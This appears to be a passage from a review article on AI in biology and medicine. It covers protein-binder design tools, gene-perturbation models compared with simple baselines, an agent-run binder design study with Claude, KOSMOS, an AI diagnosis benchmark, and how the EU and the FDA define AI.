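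A predictive model has no distribution of sequences to draw from, so BindCraft searches for a sequence with a high score. This search may find sequences that score well only because of errors in AlphaFold 2, rather than ones that bind. *Ovo, an open-source ecosystem for de novo protein design* describes several of BindCraft's safeguards against this. BindCraft uses five versions of the AlphaFold network by default, redesigns the parts of the binder that do not touch the target with a different program, and checks the result with another version of AlphaFold and physics-based software.

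Martin Pacesa and colleagues, who developed BindCraft, reported in *Nature* in 2025 that 10% to 100% of their designs bound, depending on the target. An outside group then used BindCraft without modification to design peptides, which are shorter chains of amino acids. Their paper, *Evaluating BindCraft for Generative Design of High-Affinity Peptides*, reports strong binders for the cancer protein MDM2 and for one site on another protein, but none for the PD-1/PD-L1 pair, a common target of cancer drugs.

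### What they share with chatbots

| System | Training data | Training task | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM models | Protein sequences | Fill in hidden amino acids | Probabilities, new sequences |
| Evo 2 | Genomes | Predict the next base | Probabilities, new DNA |
| RFdiffusion | Protein structures | Remove noise | Protein backbones |
| Chatbots | Mostly text, then human ratings | Predict the next token, then satisfy the raters | Text |

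Of these models, Evo 2 is the most similar to a chatbot, because both learn by predicting what comes next. The ESM models use transformer layers, as most chatbots do, while Evo 2 combines convolutions with transformer-style attention. Evo 2 can also pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt without further training, an ability that researchers had associated with human language. Arc Institute cites a study in which Evo 2 did this better than text models of similar size. RFdiffusion has more in common with image generators than with chatbots.

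None of these biological models learned from English text. Users give Evo 2 DNA to score or continue, and cannot ask it questions. Its developers, unlike those of chatbots, did not train it to please human raters, so it has no particular tendency to produce answers people like. Most importantly, a laboratory can test a designed protein as a whole, and there is no equivalent test for a chatbot's paragraph.

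### Comparisons with simple baselines

The same techniques have been much less successful at predicting how cells respond when researchers change the activity of a gene. Such predictions could save many experiments. Several groups have used gene activity data from millions of single cells to build foundation models, which are large models trained on general data for others to adapt. One of them, scGPT, appeared in a 2024 *Nature Methods* paper with "generative AI" in its title.

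Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five foundation models and two other deep networks. Their first dataset came from an experiment that increased the activity of 100 individual genes and 124 pairs of genes in leukaemia cells. They trained the models on the results for all the single genes and half of the pairs, then had them predict the results for the other half. They repeated this with five random splits.

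They compared the models with two simple methods. The "no change" baseline predicts that the cell stays as it was. The "additive" baseline adds the effects of changing each gene alone. If some gene's activity, on a logarithmic scale, is 5 in untreated cells, 6 with gene A turned up and 7 with gene B turned up, the additive prediction for both together is 6 + 7 − 5 = 8. Neither baseline uses data on pairs.

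All seven models had substantially larger errors than the additive baseline. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also tested whether the models could find the exceptions, where effects do not simply add up. Among 124,000 combinations of a pair and a measured gene, they found 5,035 in which the result clearly differed from the sum. None of the models was better at finding these than the "no change" baseline.

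The second task was to predict the effect of changing a gene that was absent from the training experiments. The baselines were the average result over the training experiments and a linear model, which multiplies a few numbers describing each gene by fitted weights. None of the deep networks consistently beat either baseline. The best method was the linear model after it had learned from similar experiments on a different type of cell. Training on millions of cells whose genes had not been changed helped only a little. This suggests that the main shortage is of data from experiments that change genes. It may also explain why protein design has gone better, since its models learn from examples of what they are meant to produce.

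The researchers tried to be fair by asking the developers of all the models to review their code. CPA's developers sent a correction, but it made the model's results worse, so the paper reports the original version. Another model, UCE, received some measured values from the test experiments, which could only have helped it. However, three of the foundation models were not designed for this task, and the study used only four datasets, all from cells grown in laboratories.

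The original papers made the models look better partly because they used weaker comparisons. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* compared GEARS with a "no perturbation" baseline, a network-based method and CPA, but its single-gene comparisons did not include the average of the training experiments. The linear model in the scGPT paper seems to have been set up so that it predicted no change for any new gene.

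Other groups have reported similar results. *Systema* found that simple averages did about as well as CPA, GEARS and scGPT across ten datasets. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) of Pfizer also beat the leading deep networks with a simple method in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, although the title suggests that foundation models have some value. Some model builders have responded by including the linear baseline in their own evaluations of newer models, as in *PerturbNet predicts single-cell responses to unseen chemical and genetic perturbations*.

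The question is not settled. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* cites recent comparisons in which foundation models do better on other measures of accuracy, and recommends choosing a measure that suits the intended use.

### Can generated results manufacture false findings?

Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, argue that generative AI makes false discoveries more likely because it produces convincing results whether or not they are true. They measure the strength of evidence with a likelihood ratio:

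Λ = p(convincing | true) / p(convincing | false)

If a result would look convincing nine times in ten when true and once in a thousand when false, Λ is 900 and the result is strong evidence. If it would look convincing almost as often when false, Λ is close to 1 and the result provides almost no evidence, however impressive it looks.

People tend to misjudge the denominator of Λ, which is the chance of a convincing output when there is nothing to find. Kamitani and Shirakawa give an example with a million possible outputs, where an observer assumes that a convincing one would arise by chance once in a million times. If a true result has a 0.9 chance of looking convincing, Λ seems to be 900,000. But if the generator produces a convincing output one time in 50 even when there is nothing to find, the real Λ is 0.9 × 50 = 45. If the researchers also try 20 analyses and report the best, the chance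 of at least one convincing false result is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%, and Λ falls to 2.7. For a hypothesis that had a 10% chance of being true, the observer is almost certain, but the correct probability is 23%. "Phantom evidence" is the logarithm of the gap between the apparent and real ratios.

The main real example is the reconstruction of images that a person is looking at from recordings of their brain activity. A diffusion model will produce a realistic picture even if the recording contributes almost nothing, so realism is poor evidence that the method works. A much better test is whether someone can use the picture to pick out the right image from among 100 similar ones. The proposed remedy is a negative control, which means running the whole analysis on data where the effect is known to be absent and counting how often a convincing result still appears.

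The arithmetic is sound, but the numbers in the example are invented, and the paper does not measure how many false findings generative AI has caused. The brain-imaging case comes from earlier work by the same researchers, as they acknowledge. They also concede that the argument is weaker where researchers check the output with a physical experiment.

Protein design largely falls under that exception. Every binder that Watson and colleagues tested had passed the AlphaFold 2 filter, but about four in five missed the threshold for binding. The designs looked more convincing than they were, as Kamitani and Shirakawa would predict, but laboratory testing exposed the failures before anyone could mistake them for discoveries. Watson and colleagues also ran a negative control of the recommended kind. They designed proteins to hold a nickel ion with the amino acid histidine, and 18 of the 36 they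 tested bound nickel. When they replaced the histidine, binding disappeared or fell markedly in all 17 altered proteins that they could make.

Separate gene-activity models can agree because they share a fault. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues noticed that several models kept predicting surprising interactions involving the same two haemoglobin genes. Five of the seven models predicted almost no change in these genes, which respond strongly when researchers turn up other genes one at a time. The additive baseline, which sums those single-gene effects, therefore predicted a large change, and the gap between the two predictions counted as an interaction. Comparing the models' predictions with measurements exposed the fault.

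An ordinary classifier can also produce false findings of this kind, as Ambroise and McLachlan showed with shuffled colon data. Generative models add speed and outputs that look like real data.

That resemblance matters most when researchers use the outputs as data. Öz describes an argument by the computational biologist Thomas Burger, who distinguishes generated ideas, which an experiment will test, from generated data, which are used in place of an experiment. A bad binder design wastes some laboratory time. But if a model fills in missing measurements or cleans up a noisy signal, it may add a pattern that was never in the sample. Burger thinks this danger is more common than an invented discovery, because the altered values are mixed with real ones and the researcher may have no reason to check them.

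## Chatbots and agents that run bioinformatics software, from 2023

Unlike Evo 2, chatbots can answer questions in English, but they draw mainly on what people have written. In 2023, researchers began connecting language models to the programs biologists already used, so a request in plain English could start a database search or a structure prediction.

### A language model and a structure predictor on one task

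The table compares AlphaFold 2 with a general language model, without access to other software, on the task of predicting a protein's three-dimensional structure from its sequence. Companies rarely publish how much computing their best language models require, so the language model figures are Meta's, for the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in 2024. The AlphaFold 2 figures come from Jumper and colleagues.

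| | General language model | AlphaFold 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | About 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), mostly text | Experimental structures, aligned protein sequences and its own confident predictions |
| Output | Text | A position for every atom except hydrogen |
| Stated confidence | A phrase or percentage in the text | A score from 0 to 100 for each amino acid |
| Typical error | A fluent but false statement | Domains at the wrong angle, or one shape for a protein that has two |
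| Means of checking | Look up each claim | Compare the coordinates with an experiment |
| Computing for training | About 31 million GPU-hours | 128 processor cores for about 11 days |
| Computing for one answer | Usually seconds, on several GPUs | About a minute for 384 amino acids on one GPU, plus the database search |

During training, AlphaFold 2 was penalised according to how far its predicted atoms were from their real positions, whereas a language model is penalised according to the probability it gave to the next token. A language model can write out atomic coordinates, and it may describe haemoglobin correctly because thousands of authors have done so. But a newly sequenced protein has no such descriptions to learn from, and ordinary training on text does not measure how far a guessed atom is from its real position.

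AlphaFold 2's developers checked its confidence scores against real structures. A chatbot generates a confidence percentage the same way it generates the rest of its answer, so a biologist would have to test such percentages on known proteins to learn whether they are good estimates.

Llama's training took roughly 900 times as many processor-hours as AlphaFold 2's, on much faster chips. That training covers every subject Llama can write about, but AlphaFold 2 is the better tool for predicting protein structures.

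### How researchers joined the two

A language model can use other software because commands are text. The model writes a command, such as a BLAST search for a sequence. A surrounding program recognizes the command, runs it and adds the result to the text the model is continuing. The model can then use the result in its answer or write another command. An agent repeats this loop until it has finished the task.

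In 2023, Qiao Jin and colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health introduced GeneGPT, a system that gave a language model instructions and examples for searching public gene databases and running BLAST. GeneGPT averaged 0.83 out of 1 on a set of questions about genes and DNA sequences, while ChatGPT, without access to these tools, averaged 0.12.

Looking up a gene takes one or two commands, while designing a binder takes thousands, run in several programs that are hard to install, with many decisions in between.

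### The Claude binder study

In *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, Shanehsazzadeh (2026) tested whether a language model could run the whole process of designing protein binders. Two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview, designed binders against 16 target proteins.

Anthropic's staff first wrote a protocol prompt of about 16,000 words. Roughly a third of it is scientific guidance, and the rest is instructions for dividing work among copies of the model, checking results and spreading the computing budget over the available time. The staff revised these instructions over several trial runs until Claude could keep working for a day or two, and then made no further changes to them.

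The prompt required 30 new proteins per target, each 50 to 120 amino acids long. It specified the open-source programs to use and the score for ranking the designs. Seven structure generators each had to supply at least 50 backbones per target, and the final 30 designs had to come from at least three generators. The prompt did not include a binding site on the target or a starting sequence.

Each model worked on 14 targets at once for 48 hours in one format and on a single target for 24 hours in the other. According to Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), the long runs could use up to 12,500 hours on Nvidia H100 processors and the short runs up to 2,500. That is about 30 processor-hours per finished design in the long runs and 83 in the short ones. The budgets of $50,000 for the long runs and $10,000 for the short ones covered only the specialised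 programs. Claude had no limit on tokens, so the full cost was higher.

Once a run had started, people approved access requests and restarted crashed sessions, but gave no scientific advice. Claude read about each target, chose which part to model and which site to bind, installed the programs, and generated and scored candidates. It usually refined the best ones in further rounds before ranking its final 30.

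Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio in Switzerland and Twist Bioscience in California, then made the proteins and measured binding, mostly with an optical method that detects molecules sticking to a surface. Adaptyv Bio attached each design to a sensor and washed the target over it at five concentrations. Twist Bioscience first joined each design to part of an antibody. Anthropic shuffled the sequences before sending them. Neither company knew which model had produced a design, how Claude had ranked it or what the other company had found.

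One target clumped together and gave no usable measurements, which left 1,320 designs against 15 targets.

| Run | Targets | Designs | Bound | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, all targets at once | 13 | 390 | 88 | 22.6% |
| Mythos Preview, all targets at once | 13 | 390 | 104 | 26.7% |
| Mythos Preview, one target at a time | 15 | 450 | 158 | 35.1% |
| Opus 4.8, one target at a time | 2 | 90 | 4 | 4.4% |
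| Total | 15 | 1,320 | 354 | 26.8% |

The last Opus row includes 30 extra designs that Anthropic's staff picked from Claude's candidates using a fixed rule. Two of them bound.

The two companies agreed on 89% of the 1,235 designs that both measured. Shanehsazzadeh wrote the rule for combining their results after both had reported, but this made little difference, since Adaptyv Bio's own classification gives 336 binders instead of 354.

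Success depended far more on the target than on the model. For TREM2, a receptor on immune cells, 72 of 90 designs bound, but none of the 90 designs for MBP, a bacterial protein with a smooth surface, did. Claude found binders for the other 14 targets, though the results for two were marginal, with 3 of 90 designs binding to one and 1 of 30 to the other. Mythos Preview did better when it worked on one target at a time, but it also had 2.8 times the computing budget per target, which may explain the improvement.

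### Comparisons with human designers

Adaptyv Bio had already run open design contests or hackathons on six of the targets, which allows a rough comparison. For RBX1, part of the cell's system for destroying proteins, 28 of Claude's 90 designs bound, against 9 of 245 contest entries. When the company measured Claude's best RBX1 design alongside the contest winner, Claude's bound more tightly, with a dissociation constant of 3.9 nanomolar against 45 nanomolar. Claude had clearly higher success rates on four of the six targets and similar rates on the other two. However, its reading list included reports or results from four of the contests, an advantage the original entrants did not have.

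Publicity for the study overstated its results. Adaptyv wrote that Claude surpassed the success rates of all Adaptyv's contests, and that its rate for the enzyme 15-PGDH was more than three times as high. For that enzyme, Claude produced one binder in 30 designs and the contest produced one in 106, a difference that could easily be chance. Anthropic wrote that Claude designs binders as well as or better than leading human experts. Shanehsazzadeh makes no such claim, because nobody gave experts the same tools, budget and deadline.

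### What Claude contributed

The paper lists Claude Science, the software in which the models ran, as its first author and Shanehsazzadeh as its only human author.

| Contributor | Work |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff | Chose the targets, wrote the protocol, set the ranking score and the quotas |
| Claude | Chose binding sites, installed and ran the programs, divided the budget, selected and ranked the designs |
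| Specialised models | Generated backbones and sequences, predicted how designs would attach |
| The two companies | Made the proteins and measured binding |

Specialised models supplied the sequences of all 1,315 designs that at least one company managed to test. A version of ProteinMPNN supplied 1,133 of them.

Claude chose sensible binding sites. Ten targets have a natural partner whose attachment site is known, and for each of eight of these, at least 91% of the designs targeted that site. But the prompt had asked for biologically relevant surfaces, so it is hard to tell how much of the credit belongs to Claude and how much to the prompt.

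The ranking is easier to assess. Shanehsazzadeh used average precision, which is higher when binders are near the top of a list. If a list of five has binders in first and fourth place, the precision is 1/1 at the first and 2/4 at the fourth, which average 0.75. Claude's rankings averaged 0.48, and random order would have given 0.35. Ranking by the specialised predictors' scores alone, recalculated afterwards, gave 0.52. Claude's rankings were useful, since 49% of its first choices bound, compared with 28% of all the designs in those lists, but they were no better than the scores the prompt had told it to rely on.

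Those scores came from three structure predictors, which Anthropic had tested on 3,532 designs from earlier studies. Together, the predictors had an average precision of about 0.65 on those designs, compared with 0.55 for AlphaFold 3. But the scores were little help in predicting that a whole target would fail. The designs for MBP had nearly the same median score as those for VEGF-A, a growth factor that 54 of 90 designs bound.

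The study shows that a language model can organize a design project, work that Anthropic says often takes specialists weeks. It does not report a run in which a simple script used the same programs with fixed settings, so it is unknown whether Claude's decisions improved the designs.

Binding to a target also doesn't mean that a protein has a drug effect. Nobody tested whether any of the 354 binders changed what its target does, and nobody determined any binder's structure. Adaptyv points out that a drug candidate must also be stable, possible to manufacture, work in cells, and prove safe and effective in living bodies. Small proteins of this kind are also not a standard type of medicine.

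In Anthropic's other experiment, Claude Opus 5 analysed a laboratory's raw files without a specialised predictor. The files came from two instruments that chemists use to identify a compound and measure its purity. Claude worked out an undocumented file format, wrote its own analysis code and calculated a purity of 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's 96.33%. It first reported that four signals had disappeared in a follow-up measurement, then checked and corrected this to two. This was one routine sample, but it shows that an agent can sometimes write the software it needs.

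### KOSMOS and radiation biology

Some agents also propose scientific claims. KOSMOS searches the literature, analyses data and writes up hypotheses. In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) checked three of KOSMOS's hypotheses about gene activity and radiation. They counted how often randomly chosen genes gave a result at least as strong, a negative control much like those Kamitani and Shirakawa recommend.

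| KOSMOS's claim | Data | Result | Random genes that did as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five DNA-damage genes predict the response of p53, a protein that reacts to damage | 4 cell lines | Correlation −0.40 | 75.6% |
| The gene OGT predicts how far radiation turns one group of genes down | 16 cell lines | Correlation 0.23 | 34.1% |
| The gene CDO1 predicts how far radiation turns another group up | 16 cell lines | Correlation 0.70 | 0.39% |
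| Twelve genes predict the return of prostate cancer | 248 patients | Concordance 0.613 | 1.7% |

Concordance is the chance that, of two patients, the one with the higher score relapses first, so a concordance of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The OGT and CDO1 claims belonged to a single hypothesis. Nusrat and Nusrat judged the p53 claim false and the CDO1 claim well supported. They called the twelve-gene score uncertain because, by another measure, 37% of random gene sets separated high-risk from low-risk patients just as strongly.

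The support for CDO1 is weaker than it looks. In a dataset of 20,000 genes, 0.39% is still 78 genes, and KOSMOS had picked CDO1 using the same 16 cell lines that Nusrat and Nusrat used to check it. They acknowledge this reuse, which resembles the selection bias that Ambroise and McLachlan found in cancer classifiers. A fair test would need new cell lines. Three hypotheses are also too few to estimate how often KOSMOS is right.

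The p53 claim rested on four cell lines. A biologist would probably have questioned the correlation at once if it had come without an explanation, but Nusrat and Nusrat suspect that KOSMOS gave it a convincing one from known biology.

### Scientists judge AI hypotheses

A much larger study, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), asked scientists to judge AI-generated ideas based on their own work. It contacted the scientists behind 121,640 preprints, 88% of which were in biology or medicine. Language models, 26 in all, received the background and unsolved puzzle from each paper, but not its hypotheses, and proposed their own. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 gave usable ratings of how novel, feasible and probable the ideas were, and whether they would pursue them.

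The models rarely proposed that an expected effect was absent, for example that a gene has no influence on a disease. Only 0.8% of the papers contained such a hypothesis, but every model proposed one much less often. For 90.6% of the papers that did contain one, none of the models proposed one. Bao and colleagues suggest that the models learned this tendency from the scientific literature, where negative results often go unpublished. The models did well in other respects, and those that reason at length before answering produced hypotheses as varied as the ones in the papers.

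Language models were poor judges of the ideas. They rated almost everything as fairly good, and no model's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings. On a scale of 1 to 9, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the AI hypotheses an average of 6.67 for novelty and the authors' hypotheses 4.36, but the scientists' ratings do not support that preference. A fairly small model that Bao and colleagues trained on the scientists' ratings did up to 27% better than the leading judge models.

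These ratings are opinions, and nobody tested whether the hypotheses were true. Scientists were also more willing to pursue ideas that resembled their own. But the results suggest that if a laboratory used one language model to propose experiments and another to choose among them, few weak ideas would be rejected before someone spent money on them.

### Microsoft's diagnosis study

A language model can make a medical diagnosis itself. Microsoft's MAI-DxO uses one language model to play a panel of five doctors, according to DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026). One doctor lists the three most likely diseases, and another chooses up to three tests per round. A third argues against the favoured diagnosis, a fourth watches the cost, and the fifth checks the reasoning for contradictions.

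DoNews describes a patient with weak legs, frequent falls, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 on its own focused on nerve disease and missed the diagnosis. With the panel, the system linked the gum symptoms to an earlier stomach bypass and a diet with little fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and diagnosed scurvy.

In *SDBench*, a test by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, the system sees a short summary of a case and can ask questions or order tests. A program called the gatekeeper answers from the full case report, or invents a realistic result if the report has none. When the system gives its final diagnosis, a judge program scores it from 1 to 5 against the true one, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct.

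The results appeared in *Science* in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives these figures:

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% with reference materials, 22% without |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy's *AI vs doctors* (2025) criticized an earlier version of the study, Nori, Daswani and colleagues' *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), for comparing the system with only 21 generalist doctors, who could not use textbooks or consult colleagues. The new study answers part of this objection, finding that reference materials closed less than a quarter of the gap between the doctors and the system. But the doctors still worked alone, on cases that would normally go to specialists or a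 team.

The panel may matter less than the language model behind it. According to Begeek's *DxO* (2026), results depended heavily on the model, and the panel added little in the emergency cases. A separate study in *Science* found that OpenAI's o1 outperformed doctors on several kinds of diagnostic reasoning, including real emergency cases, according to epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026).

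The lead over the doctors is too large to dismiss, but it comes from a simulation. Every case had a diagnosis to find, whereas many people who see a doctor have nothing serious. The study also did not measure patient outcomes, which the MASAI mammography trial did for a much narrower task. The title of Microsoft AI's announcement, *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), is therefore stronger than the study supports. Microsoft plans a trial at a Boston hospital in which patients will talk to the system and doctors will assess them independently.

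### Do chatbots do this kind of science?

Chatbots still do not do the central calculations in protein design themselves. Claude ran programs that predict how proteins fold, and the quality of its rankings came from those programs' scores. A biologist who wants a protein's structure still needs a structure predictor, or an agent that runs one.

The statement no longer describes how researchers work. For 16 targets, a language model chose the sites, set up the software, discarded bad candidates and decided what to send to the laboratory, all of which are part of the science. It had no scientific help beyond the written protocol. The statement never fit diagnosis well, because much of the evidence reaches a doctor as words, and language models learn from words.

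## Which of these methods are called AI, and by whom

A news report on the Claude binder study would probably use "AI" for both the language model and the structure predictors it ran. Twenty years earlier, many researchers who trained predictors on biological data avoided the term, although the founders of the ISMB conference had come from AI research. The usual name for such methods has changed several times since 2000, often without any change in the methods.

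### From data mining back to AI

By the 1990s, AI had a reputation for promising too much. *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, by the historian Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM, describes an "AI winter" that lasted through that decade and the early 2000s, when the field turned towards probability and large datasets. Many researchers preferred other names for this work, such as "data mining", which meant searching large databases for useful patterns, and "statistical learning", the statisticians' term for fitting predictive models.

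The names for these methods overlapped almost completely. Ian Witten and Eibe Frank planned to call their textbook *Practical Machine Learning*, but put "data mining" in the title for marketing reasons. Trevor Hastie, Robert Tibshirani and Jerome Friedman called their 2001 textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning: Data Mining, Inference, and Prediction*. One of its opening examples is gene expression in tumours. Golub's group had called the same kind of analysis "class prediction", and by 2007 Tarca and colleagues were calling it machine learning.

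"Machine learning" became the dominant term in the 2010s. Haigh reproduces a chart from Google's Ngram tool in which the phrase overtakes "artificial intelligence" and "computer science". The tool counts words in books, so it is only a rough guide to what scientists call their own work.

The AI researcher Michael Wooldridge wrote that many machine-learning experts would be surprised, and possibly irritated, to hear their work called AI. Haigh thinks this was already out of date when Wooldridge's book appeared in 2021. If so, machine learning was being called AI again before ChatGPT. Haigh is convinced that the label returned because "machine learning" sounds technical, while everyone has seen artificial intelligence in films. That is plausible, but Haigh does not test it. ChatGPT then narrowed the meaning of "AI". When people at Haigh's university mention AI, they now almost always mean generative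 AI rather than work such as protein folding.

According to Healthcare Brew (2025), the American Medical Association prefers the term "augmented intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" because it holds that such software should not make decisions without a human professional.

### The AI effect

Larry Tesler, a computer scientist at Xerox, observed that "intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". Similarly, people stop calling a method AI once it is routine and they understand how it works, a pattern known as the AI effect.

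In 1993 Clark and colleagues listed hidden Markov models among the AI technologies at the first ISMB conference. A biologist who today uses HMMER, which is based on these models, would probably call it a search program.

Methods do not always lose the AI label as they become familiar. BLAST became routine, but hardly anyone had ever called it AI. Expert systems such as MYCIN are decades old and still appear in histories of AI. Neural networks were used in work on protein structure by 1988, were called "machine learning" for years, and are now the first thing most people think of as AI. Fashion, marketing and the research community a method comes from influence the label, as well as familiarity.

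### Definitions with legal force

The most influential official definition comes from the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. Its 2019 version covered machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has used a definition with the same wording, according to the law firm King & Spalding. In 2023 the OECD added "content" to the outputs, to make clear that the definition includes generative AI. It also specified that an AI system "infers" how to produce its outputs.

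The definition in the European Union's AI Act closely follows the 2023 version. It has applied since 2 February 2025, and the European Commission published draft guidelines on it four days later, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *European Commission issues guidelines on AI system definition in EU AI Act* (2025). The Commission published the final text, *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), in July.

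The Commission divides the definition into seven elements, but most of them exclude very few programs. Any program runs on a machine, and a program has enough autonomy if it calculates an output that nobody specified exactly. The program does not have to keep learning after release. The most important test is whether the system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs".

Two families of techniques can meet this test: machine learning and systems that reason from knowledge supplied by experts. The Commission's examples of machine learning include spam filters, diagnostic software trained on labelled medical images, and programs that group chemical compounds to suggest new treatments. For the second family, it names early expert systems for medical diagnosis as a prominent example, and these seem to include MYCIN.

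The guidelines also describe software that falls outside the definition:

- basic data processing, such as filtering a database or drawing charts
- classical heuristics, such as a chess program that searches ahead and scores positions by fixed rules
- established optimization methods, with linear and logistic regression as examples
- simple predictors, such as one that always returns the historical average

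The Commission concedes that regression can infer, but argues that it does not go beyond "basic data processing". It treats a system's many years of established use as one sign of this. The AI effect, the tendency to stop calling methods AI once they are familiar, has thus become close to a legal criterion.

These boundaries are hard to apply consistently. The Commission counts expert systems as AI but excludes programs that only execute rules written by people. It also later refers to "non-AI medical device expert systems". It includes "search and optimisation methods" but excludes the chess program, which works by searching. It also excludes any system whose performance a basic statistical rule can match. Read literally, this exclusion would cover some of the gene-activity models that Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tested, at least for the tasks on which an average did as well.

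The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The European Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act, which also exempts systems built solely for scientific research. A laboratory that uses AlphaFold 2 to study a protein therefore has little reason to care whether the program counts as AI under the Act, though a company selling diagnostic software may care a great deal about how its product is classified.

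### The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices

In the United States, the FDA regulates medical devices, which can include software intended to diagnose or treat disease. In 2021 it began publishing a list of authorized "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-enabled" devices. The FDA has since dropped "machine learning" from the list's title, which is now *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*.

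The agency finds devices for the list mainly by looking for AI-related terms in their public summaries and official classifications, so whether a device appears can depend on how its manufacturer described it. The agency warns that the list is not comprehensive.

Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu (2025), in *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* (*JAMA Network Open*), counted 950 devices authorized by June 2024, of which 723 (76%) were in radiology. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 entries on the FDA's list by June 2026, 76.2% of them in radiology. These entries represent about 1,195 distinct devices, because new versions of a product often get their own entries. Annual authorizations rose from 18 in 2016 to 335 in 2025.

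About a quarter of the entries are scanners and other imaging equipment, in which AI typically sharpens the picture or helps position the patient. Laboratory medicine, the area closest to bioinformatics, has very few entries. Alshahrani counts ten in pathology, seven in microbiology and one in immunology.

Some devices seem to have gained the AI label long after they went on sale. Sivakumar and colleagues counted 33 authorizations from 1995 to 2015, while Alshahrani, using a later copy of the FDA's list, counted 42 for the same years. The FDA most likely added older devices in the meantime, though the two studies may have applied different criteria.

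The FDA cleared 96% of the listed devices through a route called 510(k), in which a manufacturer shows that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. Alshahrani cites research that traced these chains of equivalence and found that many AI devices descend from devices without AI. Under 510(k), a neural network can be equivalent to an older program if it serves the same use and performs comparably.

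Being on the list is also weak evidence that a device helps patients. Sivakumar and colleagues examined the public documents for 717 radiology devices and found clinical testing for 29% of them, prospective testing (on cases collected after the study began) for 5%, and tests that included a human operator for 8%. Only six devices had all three. The documents may leave out some tests, but trials on the scale of MASAI are clearly rare.

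### Generative AI in medical devices

A spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 AI devices, but none that used generative AI. The Congressional Research Service had reached the same conclusion in June in *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026).

Whether a method is called generative AI depends on what "generative" means. *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices* (2025) classified 1,016 authorizations and found that over 100 devices used AI to generate data, though none used a large language model. Software that reconstructs a scan from incomplete measurements creates an image, and some of it may contain a generative model in the technical sense. But few people would call it generative AI, because it does not take requests in plain language or produce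 whatever the user asks for.

UpDoc is an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin. In June 2026, its maker announced that the FDA had cleared what the company called the first software device with patient-facing language models, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026). The announcement appears to contradict the spokesperson's statement three months later.

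The clearance documents suggest an explanation. Patients can report their blood sugar, meals and symptoms by voice or chat, but the app calculates each dose based "solely" on a treatment plan set by their doctor (FDA, 2025). In an earlier document for its advisers, the FDA defined a generative AI device as one in which generative methods are "integral". It may have decided that a language model that only collects readings and passes on instructions does not meet that definition.

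The FDA classified UpDoc as a drug-dose calculator. Its *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for the device does not mention artificial intelligence, machine learning or language models, so a search for those terms would miss it. The FDA says it will look for ways to tag devices that contain language models, and has encouraged manufacturers to mention the models in their summaries.

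The FDA has not yet settled how it will judge devices that are generative by its own definition. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which it stresses is neither guidance nor policy. The main difficulty is that a generative device may accept so many inputs, and produce so many outputs, that nobody can test them all. The paper therefore describes an approach based on how medical schools and hospitals assess doctors. A device would first undergo benchmark tests, and its makers would then confirm its performance in clinical use. Expectations would rise with the device's autonomy and the clinical importance of its task, according to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI*.

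The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Many manufacturers will build on another company's language model, which can change without their involvement, so the monitoring might have to cover that model too. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, healthcare providers and companies sent in hundreds of comments.

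Several generative products, including tools that draft reports on chest X-rays, have received the FDA's "breakthrough" designation, which speeds up review but does not permit sale. The FDA does not oversee general-purpose chatbots, according to MedTech Dive, even though many people consult them about their health.

### Six methods under four definitions

The table applies these definitions to six methods from earlier sections. The entries are interpretations of the published texts, not official rulings.

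| Method | AI under the OECD definition | AI under the Commission's guidelines | Eligible for the FDA list | Generative AI in the public sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLAST | Doubtful | Probably not | No, research tool | No |
| Profile hidden Markov model | Yes | Unclear | No, research tool | No |
| Gene-expression classifier | Yes | Depends on the technique | Yes, if sold as a medical test | No |
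| AlphaFold 2 | Yes | Yes | No, research tool | No |
| RFdiffusion | Yes | Yes | No, research tool | Debatable |
| Chatbot | Yes | Yes | Only if intended for a medical purpose | Yes |

BLAST is close to the Commission's description of a classical heuristic because it searches by fixed rules, even though its scoring matrix comes from data.

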